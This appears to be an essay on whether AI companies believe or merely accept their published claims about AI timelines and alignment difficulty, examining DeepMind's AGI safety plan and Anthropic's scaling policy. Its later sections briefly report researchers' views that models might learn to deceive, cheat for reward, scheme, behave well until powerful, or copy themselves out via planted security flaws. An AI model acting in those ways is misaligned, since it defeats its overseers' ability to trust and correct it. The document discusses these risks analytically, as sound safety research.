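Large teams are a problem for Buckwalter because when a paper has hundreds or thousands of authors, at least one will probably disbelieve its main claim. He calls such a paper an "incredulous collaboration". One of his replies is that teams should weaken the claim until everyone can believe it, roughly as the Fermilab physicists did with their title. Another is that the group may believe the claim even if some authors do not.

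The appeal to group belief fits poorly with Buckwalter's reason for requiring authors to believe their claims, which is that belief responds to evidence. On Gilbert's account, a team can believe something that none of its members believes, and can adopt that belief to end a long meeting. Such a belief would satisfy Buckwalter's rule without making the paper any more likely to be right. De Ridder's account of group belief would serve Buckwalter better because it requires members to trust how they reached the conclusion. Weakening the claim seems better still, since it works whichever account of group belief is correct.

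### Readers outside the field

In *Science, assertion, and the common ground*, Dethier (2022) argues that the ordinary rules of assertion apply to scientists, but that what people may assert depends on what they and their audience take for granted. If two friends agree to assume something for the sake of argument, one can state what follows from it without misleading the other. Similarly, specialists know that a research paper reports what the new study suggests and sets aside much of the earlier evidence, and they can combine the two themselves. Dethier cites review articles as evidence of this practice, because scientists would hardly need them if every paper's conclusions reflected all the evidence.

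Publishing a claim one doesn't believe can be wrong when people outside the field will read it. Dethier imagines Edward, a climate scientist whose new method, taken alone, suggests that humans have contributed less to global warming than scientists thought. Edward knows that, given thirty years of research, the most likely explanation is an error in his method, and that media outlets which deny climate change will seize on his paper. He publishes anyway, writing that the new evidence "strongly indicates" a smaller human contribution. His colleagues take this as a reason to investigate the method, while the outlets use it to argue against any action on climate change. Dethier thinks Edward acted wrongly, because he knew who would read the paper and wrote as if only specialists would.

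Dang and Bright restrict their argument to what scientists tell other scientists, and say that statements to policy-makers have to meet a different standard. They would not excuse a company that told the public or a government something it did not believe. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 appeared in recommendations to the White House, so Bragg's example does not cover it. Technical papers by AI companies are less clear-cut. They are written in specialist language, but investors, journalists and officials read them too, and the companies know it. That puts their authors closer to Edward's position than to Bragg's.

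The case studies also involve different pressures. The Fermilab physicists had careers and reputations at stake, but they were arguing about what their data showed. People who draft a company's statement may also have to consider customers, regulators and the share price, which could make the statement sound more or less confident than the company's researchers are. Mistakes in company statements may also be harder to correct. Barkla could do his own X-ray experiments and answer Bragg in *Nature*, but outsiders usually cannot repeat tests on a model that a company has not released. A scientist who rejects her team's paper can usually ask to have her name removed, but an employee who doubts a sentence beginning "we expect" cannot do this because the statement doesn't name her.

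Hanna's team could therefore reasonably write in a conference paper that current training methods will not scale, even if only Hanna believed it, provided that their study supported the claim and other researchers could test it. If the company repeated the sentence to investors, the investors might use it to decide whether to buy shares, and few would know what evidence the team had set aside. The company would need better grounds than the paper did, or would need to word the claim more carefully.

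## How to tell from outside whether a company believes or accepts

An investor who reads "We think current training methods will not scale" usually cannot question the people who approved the sentence, so she can only compare it with the company's other publications and actions. She also has to ask whether the company has a view of its own, since an AI company looks very different from five people in a meeting.

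### Who can commit a company

In Gilbert's basic case, the members of a group openly express to each other that they are ready to commit themselves. The thousands of employees of a large AI company have never done this about how difficult alignment is, and most have never met. They can therefore be jointly committed only through operative members, such as the board, whom they have authorized in advance.

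It isn't obvious that employees have authorized anyone to decide what they believe as a group. A researcher who signs an employment contract agrees with the company to do certain work and follow certain policies. She makes no agreement with her colleagues, and she may not think she is letting the board decide what "we" believe. De Ridder allows that joining a group can count as authorization if people understand membership that way. Members of a political party probably do, but many employees would say they only took a job.

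Contracts also weaken Gilbert's main evidence for joint commitment, which is that members feel entitled to rebuke anyone who contradicts the group. If an engineer tells a journalist that her company's forecast is nonsense, her manager can rebuke her for breaking the company's press rules. An objection such as "That isn't what we think" from a colleague with no authority over her would be better evidence of joint commitment.

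It is safer to apply Gilbert's account only to the few people who settle the company's position. They do talk to each other, and a convention can then make their view the company's. In a company dominated by its founder, that may be the founder alone. De Ridder treats a procedure in which one member "calls the shots" as a limiting case and sets it aside. A founder who decides alone has nobody to be jointly committed with, and it is hard to separate what the company believes from what the founder thinks.

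### Essays, policies and papers

Outsiders rarely learn who settled a position, but the way a company signs a document gives them some idea.

| Document | Who answers for it | Is it the company's view? |
|---|---|---|
| An essay by the chief executive | The chief executive | Not until someone with the authority to do so adopts it for the company |
| An unsigned policy | The company | Yes, although readers may not learn who approved it |
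| A paper with named authors | The authors | Usually not, although it may be their team's view |
| A paper signed by the company | The company | Yes, as far as the paper's conclusions go |

The essay is the hardest to classify because its author, a chief executive, can commit the company in other settings. It helps to know whether the essay appeared on a personal website or the company's, and whether it uses "I" or "we".

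Papers signed by a company are unusual. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Fortnow (2026), in *Authorship in the AI Age*, notes that the technical paper named only "OpenAI" as its author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told him that the whole company had achieved the result, so it would be wrong to single out the people who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Fortnow compares the paper to one on the Higgs boson by the ATLAS Collaboration, which has only the collaboration's name at the top but lists nearly three thousand authors at the end. He thinks OpenAI should also list everyone who worked on the model if it publishes its paper. Bubeck's argument is about credit, but readers could also learn something about belief from a list, because a physicist who rejects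 her collaboration's conclusion can leave her name off.

Anthropic soon announced a different disproof, and a reader pointed out under Fortnow's post that the disproof listed the company's model Claude as an author. The Association for Computing Machinery would accept neither a company nor a model as an author, because its rules, which *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes, require every author to be an identifiable human being.

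Such rules exist partly because somebody has to answer for the work. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI systems cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute. The scientists who use them must therefore answer questions about the research. By that standard, OpenAI's signature is more useful to readers than Claude's name, because a company can answer for what it signs.

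OpenAI writes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its system generated the arguments but that "we take responsibility for their correctness". So a company can adopt a conclusion that none of its employees worked out. But it can take responsibility for a claim without believing it, just as a manufacturer can guarantee a kettle for ten years without believing that every kettle will last that long. The difference hardly matters for OpenAI's proofs, which the company also released in a form that a computer can check, but it matters more for a forecast, which nobody can check in advance.

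### Speaking personally

Employees of AI companies often say that they are speaking only for themselves. If one of them says, "Personally, I doubt our forecast," she implies that the company has a view that differs from hers. Her remark doesn't show whether that view is a belief, because Gilbert and her critics both expect people to talk this way. For Gilbert, "personally" signals that the employee is departing from what Gilbert and Pilchman call "the company line". For a rejectionist, the employee can doubt a forecast she accepts at work, just as Cohen's trial lawyer can doubt at dinner what he accepts in court.

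A general disclaimer shows even less. De Ridder's paper on group belief ends with one, which says that his opinions do not necessarily reflect those of the Dutch Research Council and the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which helped fund the paper. Neither organization is likely to have a view on group belief. Similarly, an employee who writes "views my own" on her profile is asking people not to treat her statements as the company's, and the company may have no position on the subject.

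Agreement among employees isn't good evidence of the company's belief either. Gilbert and Pilchman point out that people may come to believe what their group believes because they are committed to expressing it. If most employees share a forecast a year after the company published it, the company may have persuaded them.

Employees at the leading AI developers disagree about the pace of AI progress. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that many of them expect AI to automate their jobs soon, but that their dates vary widely. In the same article, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki says what he thinks AI will be able to do by September and what the company is "aiming for" by March 2028. His remark about 2028 states a goal, which is neither a belief nor an acceptance, since people can aim at something they think they will probably miss.

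### Four tests

An outsider who is satisfied that a company has a view can ask four questions about it. The first three come from the contrasts rejectionists draw between belief and acceptance, and the fourth from de Ridder's condition that the operative members trust their procedure.

1. Reasons: does the company support the claim with evidence that it is true, or with the needs of a plan?
2. Consistency: does the company tell every audience the same thing, and rely on it in everything it does?
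3. Change: does the company revise the claim when the evidence changes, or when its interests do?
4. Procedure: did the people who settled the claim regard their way of settling it as a good way to find the truth?

Signs of acceptance do not rule out belief. Gilbert and Pilchman mention a philosopher who accepts God's existence as a premise in a proof and also believes in God. A company can likewise base a plan on a claim it believes. So if a claim does badly on these tests, the company may still believe it, but outsiders have less reason to think so.

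**Reasons.** This test is decisive on Townsend's account, which requires the group to settle whether a claim is true, not whether believing it would be useful. The obvious evidence is the company's own text, which may cite experiments or contain a phrase such as "for planning purposes". But outsiders can't see whether the published reasons persuaded anyone. For example, OpenAI argues that claiming human authorship of an AI-generated proof would misrepresent how the proof came about. A commenter on Fortnow's post attributed the missing names on the earlier paper to marketing before a share sale. Even if the commenter was right about the motive, Gilbert could call it a cause of the company's view and the published argument its reason. Townsend would want to know which question OpenAI was trying to answer.

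Outsiders learn more when a company admits that a claim is only an assumption than when it lists evidence. Companies often stand to gain by presenting an assumption as a finding, and less often by presenting a finding as an assumption, although a cautious lawyer might prefer "we assume" to "we believe".

Outsiders can check whether a company tells regulators, investors, customers and other researchers the same thing. They can also check whether its spending and hiring fit what it says, as Tollefsen's approach recommends. Internal budgets and plans would reveal more, because they show what a company relies on when it isn't addressing an audience, but companies rarely publish them.

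Some variation in a company's statements is harmless. A prospectus lists things that might go wrong, so a company that believes its methods will not scale may still write in its prospectus that they "may not". It would be more worrying if the company told customers that the methods will scale. Consistent wording is weaker evidence than consistent conduct, because a press office can make every document use the same words. Gilbert's account allows more variation than a rejectionist would expect from a belief, because a joint commitment applies only in certain contexts.

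Another test is what prompts a company to change its position. It comes from Wray's argument that groups adopt views to serve their goals. Outsiders can compare the dates of policy revisions, including those found in archived web pages, with the dates of research results, product launches and new laws. They cannot see the company's unpublished results, so a revision that looks arbitrary may have had a good reason.

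Evidence and interests also tend to change together. A new model gives a company both new test results and something to sell. The clearest sign that evidence caused a revision is that the revision goes against the company's interests, for example by requiring it to delay a launch. If a claim never changes, that shows little unless there was new evidence against it.

**Procedure.** De Ridder's condition doesn't require the procedure to have a record of past successes. It can therefore still apply to claims about alignment difficulty, even though nobody has a record of predicting how training methods will work on models that don't exist yet.

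The operative members can also have practical motives. The American Academy of Pediatrics states that vaccines do not cause autism. Lackey imagines that it might do so even if its members still disagreed about the evidence, and she thinks its motive would be public health, not truth. De Ridder replies that the statement is a group belief if the doctors who settled it think their deliberation was a reliable way to form a position. They can think this and care about public health too, since knowing the side effects of vaccines helps them protect patients. So writing a claim into a safety policy, or sending it to a government, does not show that a company only accepts it.

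De Ridder's account may be the best at separating beliefs from official lines, but it is also the hardest to apply from outside. Governance documents may name the people who approved a claim, and a company may publish what they read, whether they consulted anyone who disagreed, and how its earlier forecasts turned out. But his test depends on what a few people privately thought of their own discussion, and outsiders usually learn this only from a lawsuit, a leak or a former employee.

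### Standards made for individual minds

Gilbert and Pilchman would object that these tests use standards that philosophers developed for individual people. If group belief differs in kind from individual belief, a company could fail all four tests and still believe what it publishes.

De Ridder rejects a similar defence of the idea that groups can believe at will. He finds it ad hoc to say that belief is involuntary only in individuals, unless one can explain why groups should be different. That demand is fair, but there is a reason groups differ on the consistency test. A person has the same mind in every setting, whereas a company's departments may not read each other's documents. A sales brochure might therefore contradict the safety policy because nobody compared them.

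The other tests are easier to defend because they are about truth, and Gilbert and Pilchman suggest that belief may aim at truth in groups as well as in people. If they are right, it is reasonable to ask whether any believer's views respond to evidence. Gilbert could still object to the procedure test, because it checks for this aim using the operative members' private opinions. The delegates in her bombing example aimed at truth in what they said to each other, whatever they privately thought of their discussion.

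### The tests applied to one sentence

Suppose Hanna's company puts her team's sentence, "We think current training methods will not scale," into an unsigned safety policy. Over the next two years, an outsider collects the following records.

| Test | What she finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The policy cites experiments in which one training method stopped working on larger models. It adds that planning for failure is safer than planning for success. | Either. The experiments support belief, but the remark about planning would be a good reason to accept the claim without believing it. |
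| Consistency | The prospectus warns that the methods "may not" scale. A sales brochure promises that the company's current methods will keep every future model reliable. | Acceptance, unless the sales staff never read the policy |
| Change | Outside researchers get the method to work on larger models. Ten months later, in the week it launches a larger model of its own, the company cites their research and changes "will not" to "may not". | Unclear. The evidence and the launch both favoured the change. |
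| Procedure | The board approved the policy. A former employee testifies that the directors spent five minutes on the sentence, mostly on how regulators would read it. | Probably acceptance |

On Gilbert's account, the company believed the sentence until it changed the wording, provided the directors had agreed to it as the company's view. On De Ridder's, the answer depends on what the directors considered in those five minutes. If they thought only about regulators, the company merely accepted the sentence. But they may have deferred to Hanna's team because they regarded it as the best available judge of the question, which doesn't take long. In that case the company believed the sentence on the word of a team in which only Hanna was convinced, and none of the public records would show that.

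Another explanation fits everything except the brochure. The company may have believed all along that its methods might fail, and accepted, as a premise for its safety policy, the stronger claim that they will fail. The outsider could check this by asking the company how likely it thought failure was when it published the policy. An answer of "about 40%" would be consistent with having accepted the stronger claim but not with having believed it.

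## Company statements about how hard alignment is

Some developers publish the assumptions behind their safety plans. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain how Google DeepMind intends to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) from causing severe harm. They plan for a system that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They write that their plan relies on "background assumptions and beliefs" about how such systems will be developed. The phrase mentions both of the attitudes in this debate, but in the body of the paper they call every item an assumption.

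The paper has thirty named authors, so it isn't obvious that this is the company's view. But they describe the plan as Google DeepMind's, and one of them, Shane Legg, co-founded the company. Legg and three of the others also wrote a post for the company's website, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), in which they say "we're sharing our views on AGI safety and security".

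The authors have limited authority. Rohin Shah, who leads the company's work on AGI safety and alignment, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that his team's role is advisory, so if it recommends against launching a model and Google's chief executive disagrees, the chief executive's decision counts. The authors are therefore not the operative members for launch decisions. They could still settle what the company thinks about alignment if its executives leave that question to them. Legg's name on both documents is some evidence that the executives do.

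### What the plan assumes

| Assumption | What it means | What the authors plan because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Current paradigm continuation | Developers will keep building the most advanced systems in broadly today's way for the foreseeable future. | Work on safety methods that fit today's way of training models. |
| No human ceiling | AI will not stop improving once it matches the most capable people. | Use AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. |
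| Uncertain timelines | Nobody knows when very capable systems will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030. | Favour "anytime" measures that the company can introduce quickly, and leave slower foundational research out of the plan. |
| Potential for acceleration | AI may automate research and so speed up its own development. | Let AI take over more of the work on safety. |
| Approximate continuity | General capabilities will not make large jumps while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. | Test and correct the methods as models improve, and leave the risks of far stronger systems for later. |

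Like the woman who budgets for her house using the highest estimates, a company can prepare for AGI by 2030 without believing that it will arrive by then. A one-in-five chance is reason enough to keep some safety measures ready. Shah and colleagues likewise want to anticipate risks in general "even before they start to appear likely".

Assuming that AI progress is continuous allows the company to do less, unlike assuming an early date for AGI. The company puts off several problems, including the new risks of superintelligence and the possibility that an AI system's goals will drift as it forms new concepts. It argues that capabilities rarely jump, so researchers will see these problems coming in time to deal with them. Even if this had a four-in-five chance of being true, the company would be taking a serious risk of being caught unprepared. So it can safely accept an early date for AGI without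 believing in it, but it should not rely on continuity unless it is confident that progress is continuous.

The assumption that AI has no human ceiling rests mostly on evidence. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating any human has reached is 2882. With that gap, the program could expect to win 98.8% of the time. Programs had also surpassed people at Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins, and AI systems were becoming more general. The research team looked for a principled argument that progress would stop at the human level and found none, though they admit that there may be one. This supports the claim that nobody knows of a ceiling, which is weaker than the assumption that none exists. The team may believe the weaker claim and accept the stronger one for planning. The difference matters little here, because preparing for superhuman systems makes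 sense in either case.

The researchers seem to believe that nobody can say when AGI will arrive. Their paper cites forecasts that disagree by decades and a study of 95 predictions about AI from before 2015, which found that experts contradicted each other and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. The post on the company's website leaves out most of this doubt. Dragan and colleagues write there that AGI "could be here within the coming years". That is compatible with the paper, partly because the post defines AGI less demandingly, as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. But someone who reads only the post will probably expect AGI sooner than someone who reads the paper.

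For acceleration, Shah and colleagues use a model from economics:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is how efficient AI software is, I is the amount of research effort, and θ is a constant. The number λ measures how much additional effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If AI does all the research, so that effort grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). As the software improves, the growth rate keeps rising if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

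Nobody has measured these numbers well for advanced AI, so the authors use evidence about other software, which they describe as mixed. The economists they cite also disagree. One expects any rapid acceleration to be at least a century away, while others give even odds of explosive growth by 2100. The authors conclude only that runaway acceleration is plausible enough to take seriously in planning. The evidence would hardly support a firmer conclusion, and this one is enough for the precautions they propose.

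### Six claims against two objections

The paper argues at greater length that the current paradigm will continue. It starts with two objections, either of which would refute this assumption if true. Progress might slow drastically before AI becomes capable of severe harm, or a new approach might replace the current one. The paper answers each objection with three claims.

| Claim | Main support | How sure the authors are |
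|---|---|---|
| 1. Computing power, data and better algorithms have driven past progress. | The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. | "Strongly supported" |
| 2. All three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for five years. | A study of power, chips, data and processing delays found that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's is feasible by 2030. | "Solid evidence" |
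| 3. This growth will keep making AI more capable. | It has done so until now. | "Reasonable support", with some uncertainty |
| 4. The current approach has a head start over any rival. | Companies have spent heavily on suitable hardware, and many people have trained in the relevant skills. | They give no rating. |
| 5. While it works, developers have less reason to invest in alternatives. | Alternatives are riskier and take longer to pay off. | They expect this "on balance", because rising costs could also push developers to look for something cheaper. |
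| 6. No mature alternative looks nearly as promising. | The authors know of none. | "Not decisive" |

This looks like belief, because the paper gives reasons to think each claim is true, admits where those reasons are weaker, and includes an argument against its own fifth claim. An advocate told only to assume that the paradigm will continue would not need to grade the evidence. The grades also show that the assumption goes somewhat further than the argument supports. A reader who is 90% sure of the first claim, 85% sure of the second and 80% sure of the third, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 61% sure that all three are true. That may be enough to build a plan on, but it is weak support for saying flatly that the paradigm will continue.

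Some of the authors' reasons are openly practical. They look only five years ahead, to 2030, partly because they can make reasonably informed estimates over that period and partly because planning further is hard in such a fast-moving field. They also say that nobody could develop an effective safety strategy without a basic model of how AI will be built. That is a reason to adopt some model, and it would apply equally if that model were wrong.

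The five-year limit does not make the whole argument a matter of acceptance, however. Weather forecasters stop after a week or two because longer forecasts aren't very useful, and they still believe what they say about tomorrow. In Townsend's terms, Shah and colleagues chose their question partly for practical reasons, but they seem to have answered it by looking at evidence. Their remark about needing a basic model is stronger evidence of acceptance, because it suggests that they would have planned around today's methods even if they had been much less sure that those methods would last.

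They also say what would follow if they were wrong. If progress within the paradigm stalled, much of their research would lose its relevance, but the danger would shrink too, so the plan would "fail relatively gracefully". If a new paradigm took over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach. Wray argued that groups drop their views when their goals change, but they have named developments in the world that would make them drop theirs. This counts in favour of belief, though it is easy to say one would change one's mind. The real test will come if a rival approach starts to look promising after the company has spent years on the present plan.

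The company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, sounds less sure that today's methods are enough. In an interview that CMSWire published, he said there was "still plenty of headroom" in known techniques but that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". This need not contradict the paper, because Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm so broadly that such breakthroughs could easily fall within it. Their definition covers any approach that uses large amounts of computing power and data for learning and search, and it allows for new algorithms. Their two examples of a departure from the paradigm are systems that hardly learn and computer emulations of human brains.

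Such a broad assumption is easy to believe, but it justifies less of the plan. The authors concentrate on safety measures that developers can add to today's training methods. One or two big breakthroughs could leave the paradigm intact, as the authors define it, and still change training enough that some of those measures stop working. A belief that training will stay similar in the ways that matter for safety would support the plan, but the six claims provide much less evidence for it.

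### What the authors say for themselves

Two of the paper's authors have discussed it in long interviews. Samuel Albanie went through the assumptions one at a time on the podcast AXRP (2025), spending about a quarter of an hour on whether the current paradigm will continue and only about two minutes on the human ceiling. The episode covers the company's approach first and, more than an hour in, has a separate part on "Samuel's thinking about technical AGI safety". Anyone who separates the two topics this way assumes that a company's approach and an author's own thinking can differ.

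Shah makes the same separation. When Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours on December 4, 2025, Shah began by saying that his opinions were "mine alone" and not meant to represent Google or Google DeepMind. He then said that AI systems will probably not become catastrophically misaligned, a claim the plan does not depend on. He thinks such an outcome is plausible enough to justify his career, but he has seen no argument that it would happen by default.

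Shah agrees with the common argument that developers might accidentally train AI systems to deceive them, and he thinks this could happen fairly easily. But he expects developers to train models on tasks lasting weeks or a month at most, so the models would probably learn to cheat for a high score at the end of that time. Taking over the world would require much longer-term goals. Shah knows of no argument that rules out short-term cheating developing into long-term scheming. He also expects many of the underlying problems to show up early enough for researchers to work on them.

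Wiblin asked whether Shah was encouraged by how well current models behave, and Shah said not particularly. His original worry was about models whose reasoning people can't follow, and current models are not like that, so the success of alignment methods on them is weak evidence that the methods will work later. This answer is a good sign that he is reporting a belief, because well-behaved products would be convenient evidence for an employee of an AI company to cite, and he didn't rely on them. He also said what would change his mind, such as catching a model planting a security flaw so that it could later copy itself out of the company.

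A researcher who considers catastrophe likely could have signed the same paper, since signing it only required agreeing that the risk deserves preparation. The Fermilab physicists did something similar when they settled on "Evidence for the Top Quark", a title that optimists and sceptics could both believe. As a result, the paper reveals more about what Google DeepMind expects from AI progress than about how hard the company thinks alignment is. The paper says that supervising systems smarter than their supervisors is difficult and gets harder as the gap widens, and that many problems remain open. The company may have no settled view on whether its methods will succeed.

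The same goes for timelines. In October 2023, Legg said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that he expected AGI around 2028. Two years later, Shah guessed that AI systems might need another decade just to match human AI researchers. The two men had different thresholds in mind, but they clearly don't share a forecast. Both can still believe the joint statement they signed, that the date is highly uncertain and 2030 is plausible. The statement is weaker than either man's own opinion, but that is no reason to think it insincere.

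Part of the plan does look like acceptance without belief. Its second line of defence is to treat the company's AI systems as "untrusted insiders". Shah supports this although he finds it quite plausible that models will never be misaligned. He doesn't need to believe that a model is hostile to limit what it can do, just as a bank can audit its cashiers without believing they are thieves.

### Is continuity a belief?

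Outsiders have more reason to ask about continuity than about any of the other assumptions. In the interview, Shah called it a "background belief" and, a moment later, the "approximate continuity assumption". He evidently doesn't distinguish between "belief" and "assumption" as philosophers do, so his choice of words can't settle whether the team believes in continuity or only accepts it.

Shah's use of continuity is more informative, because he applies it beyond the plan in the paper. Asked whether developers should test every model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, he replied that they usually don't need to. He reasoned that because progress is fairly smooth, a company can rely on tests of an earlier model, or on tests from a month before, if it leaves a safety margin. According to Shah, Google DeepMind has worked this way since it first published its safety policy. A premise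 adopted only for a research paper would not normally also be used in decisions about product launches, so continuity does well on the test of consistency.

Shah's stated objection to mandatory tests before each release is that tight launch schedules would make the tests worse. The company would have a strong incentive to finish them as fast as possible, and could probably do them better with more time. But someone who simply wanted to release models quickly would also have a motive to believe in continuity, whatever the evidence.

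Shah applies continuity to a model's capabilities but not to its behaviour. He thinks it unlikely that a new model will be unexpectedly capable, but says that its tendency to do bad things could change a lot from one model to the next, because small changes late in training can have large effects. He therefore wants tests before release where a company's argument for safety depends on the model's good behaviour. He would have had no reason to make this distinction if he had adopted continuity just to save time, so it seems to come from what he knows about how models change.

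Gradual progress in capability gives researchers time to notice that models are becoming dangerous if misused or misaligned, but misalignment itself could still appear suddenly. Shah acknowledges a version of this problem when he says that a misaligned system might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed, and that safety methods have to work both before and after that point.

All of this shows what Shah thinks, not whether the company believes it. On Lackey's account, it would be enough for many of the operative members to share his opinion on compatible grounds. On de Ridder's account, they would also need to trust the way they settled the question, and there is little evidence that they do. Shah called Google "very paranoid" about anything it says it is doing, and said people there ask whether an action is a good idea and whether they are ready to keep doing it. That is a sensible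 check on promises, but it isn't designed to find out whether a claim about AI progress is true.

The company has also surveyed its researchers about the risks of AI and asked what had changed their minds about safety. Shah recalls that all but one named an improvement in capabilities, such as GPT-4. Their opinions responded to evidence, as beliefs should. However, a more capable model is mainly evidence that safety matters more, and it doesn't show how hard alignment will be. A survey also cannot settle the company's position unless the people in charge decide that it will.

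### Plans that leave the difficulty open

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic planned for the possibilities that alignment is easy, hard, or somewhere in between, without choosing one. Shah and colleagues describe this as the earlier discussion most similar to their own, though they put more emphasis on training models to behave well in unfamiliar situations and on monitoring and security.

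Nobody can believe all three scenarios at once, but different teams can accept different ones, just as the trial lawyer can accept her client's innocence in court without accepting it elsewhere. One team might improve methods that would be enough if alignment were easy, while another looks for signs that no known method would work. If Anthropic believed anything in 2023 about how hard alignment is, it was that nobody knew. On Gilbert's account, an employee who flatly announced that alignment was easy, or that it was impossible, would then have contradicted the company.

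This belief was reasonable, but it is hard to test from outside because almost any result fits one of the scenarios. Outsiders could learn more from how the company divided its money and staff among the scenarios. If it moved most of its safety researchers to work that is useful only when alignment is hard, outsiders could infer that it had come to take that scenario more seriously, whatever it published. But it might also have moved them only because hard scenarios need more people.

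Shah and colleagues describe OpenAI's 2022 plan as focused on getting AI to do alignment research. They also want to automate this research where possible, but to speed it up rather than as the main aim. The disagreement stems from a question about how hard alignment is. If alignment consists mostly of finding faults in models and fixing them by ordinary experiments, AI that is good at building AI should be good at alignment too. If it needs an idea nobody has had, the same AI might build more powerful systems for years without making them any safer.

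Shah takes the first view. He expects alignment research to look so much like other machine-learning research that AI will accelerate both to a similar extent, and he sees little need to prepare for this now. The paper is more cautious, predicting similar rates of acceleration in the foreseeable future but describing the longer term as uncertain. It says that safety research may need additional investment if it falls behind. A company that made automation its main aim would depend much more on Shah's view being right. That doesn't show that OpenAI believed that view in 2022, since people also commit to a method because they can think of nothing better.

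Both documents predate many of the models that now matter, and they are evidence only of what the two companies planned at the time. Methods have changed quickly. Shah recalls that two or three years before his interview, many researchers wanted to train models on more writing about alignment so that the models could help with the research. He says most now prefer to remove it from the training data, partly because models might learn from it how to imitate a malicious AI or evade safety measures.

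He uses this example to explain why companies should be slow to promise particular measures. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, used the word "commit" freely, and the company weakened that wording in later versions. Wiblin added after the interview that the third version had mostly dropped the term. Shah, who works for a competitor, thinks the strong wording was a mistake and Anthropic was right to weaken it. When Wiblin asked which measures Google DeepMind was "committing" to in its own plan, Shah corrected the word to "planning to do". A company can be sure of the claims behind a plan and still want to be free to change the plan, so cautious wording about the plan is weak evidence of how firmly the company believes those claims.

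## Safety thresholds treated as passed before the company has decided

The firmly worded early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy led to the clearest case of a company acting on a claim it declined to assert. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. It had designed these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But when it announced the safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them.

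The policy calls such a level of ability a capability threshold and assigns a set of safeguards to it. All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under the baseline set, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), but the company switched to ASL-3 for Opus 4. ASL-3 adds programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with weapons, along with more than 100 controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The screening uses extra computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests.

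### Safe only if shown to be safe

The company's behaviour follows from a rule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force at the time. When a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested, Anthropic had to make a case that the model was far enough below each threshold. It had to identify the most likely ways of misusing the model and test whether the model had the skills they required. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get much useful help from the model, and estimate how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. If it couldn't make this case, Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

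So Anthropic would use the same safeguards for a model it knew to be dangerous and for one it couldn't show to be safe. An airline can ground a plane until its engineers clear it without claiming that the plane is broken. In a footnote, the company allowed that there could be a substantial period when it couldn't show that models were close to a threshold but also couldn't rule out the risk.

Some of Anthropic's reasons for applying stronger safeguards to Opus 4 had little to do with what the model could do. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company chose these safeguards after releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, although it had not determined whether the next one would need them. It wanted to have them ready before they became necessary and to start finding their faults early. Those would have been good reasons even if Opus 4 had turned out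 to be harmless, as is typical of reasons for acceptance. Testing then showed that Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out" the need for ASL-3.

The trial lawyer who accepts her client's innocence believes that he is guilty, whereas Anthropic's official position was that it did not know whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 safeguards. The company did state that Sonnet 3.7 had not needed those safeguards and that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 ones, so "not yet determined" was more than a stock phrase applied to every model.

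Outsiders also know who the operative members were, which is rare. The policy left the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out. On de Ridder's account, the company could believe that Opus 4 had passed the threshold only if these two trusted the way they had settled the question. But Anthropic wrote that tests for dangerous abilities are "inherently challenging" and take longer as models approach a threshold. If the two officers thought the tests had not yet settled the question, the company had no belief either way.

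"Determined" may refer to an official decision. The chief executive could have been privately convinced that Opus 4 had passed the threshold without having signed anything. The company also had a motive for delay, since few businesses want to announce that their product can help people build weapons. The wording is therefore good evidence that Anthropic had not adopted a position, but weaker evidence that the people in charge had no opinion.

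### What Anthropic has decided since

In 2025 Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the new protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. It does not appear to have published a conclusion. In a later post on biological risks, the company again called the choice to apply the protections "a precautionary decision" and gave the same reason, that it could no longer confidently rule the danger out.

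A later statement by Anthropic concerns a different ability. WDBO, a radio station, quotes a report in which Anthropic says that Opus 4 and other models from 2025 "were well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The 2025 safeguards were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. A model could be useless to an expert and still help a novice, so the statement doesn't settle whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold for helping novices.

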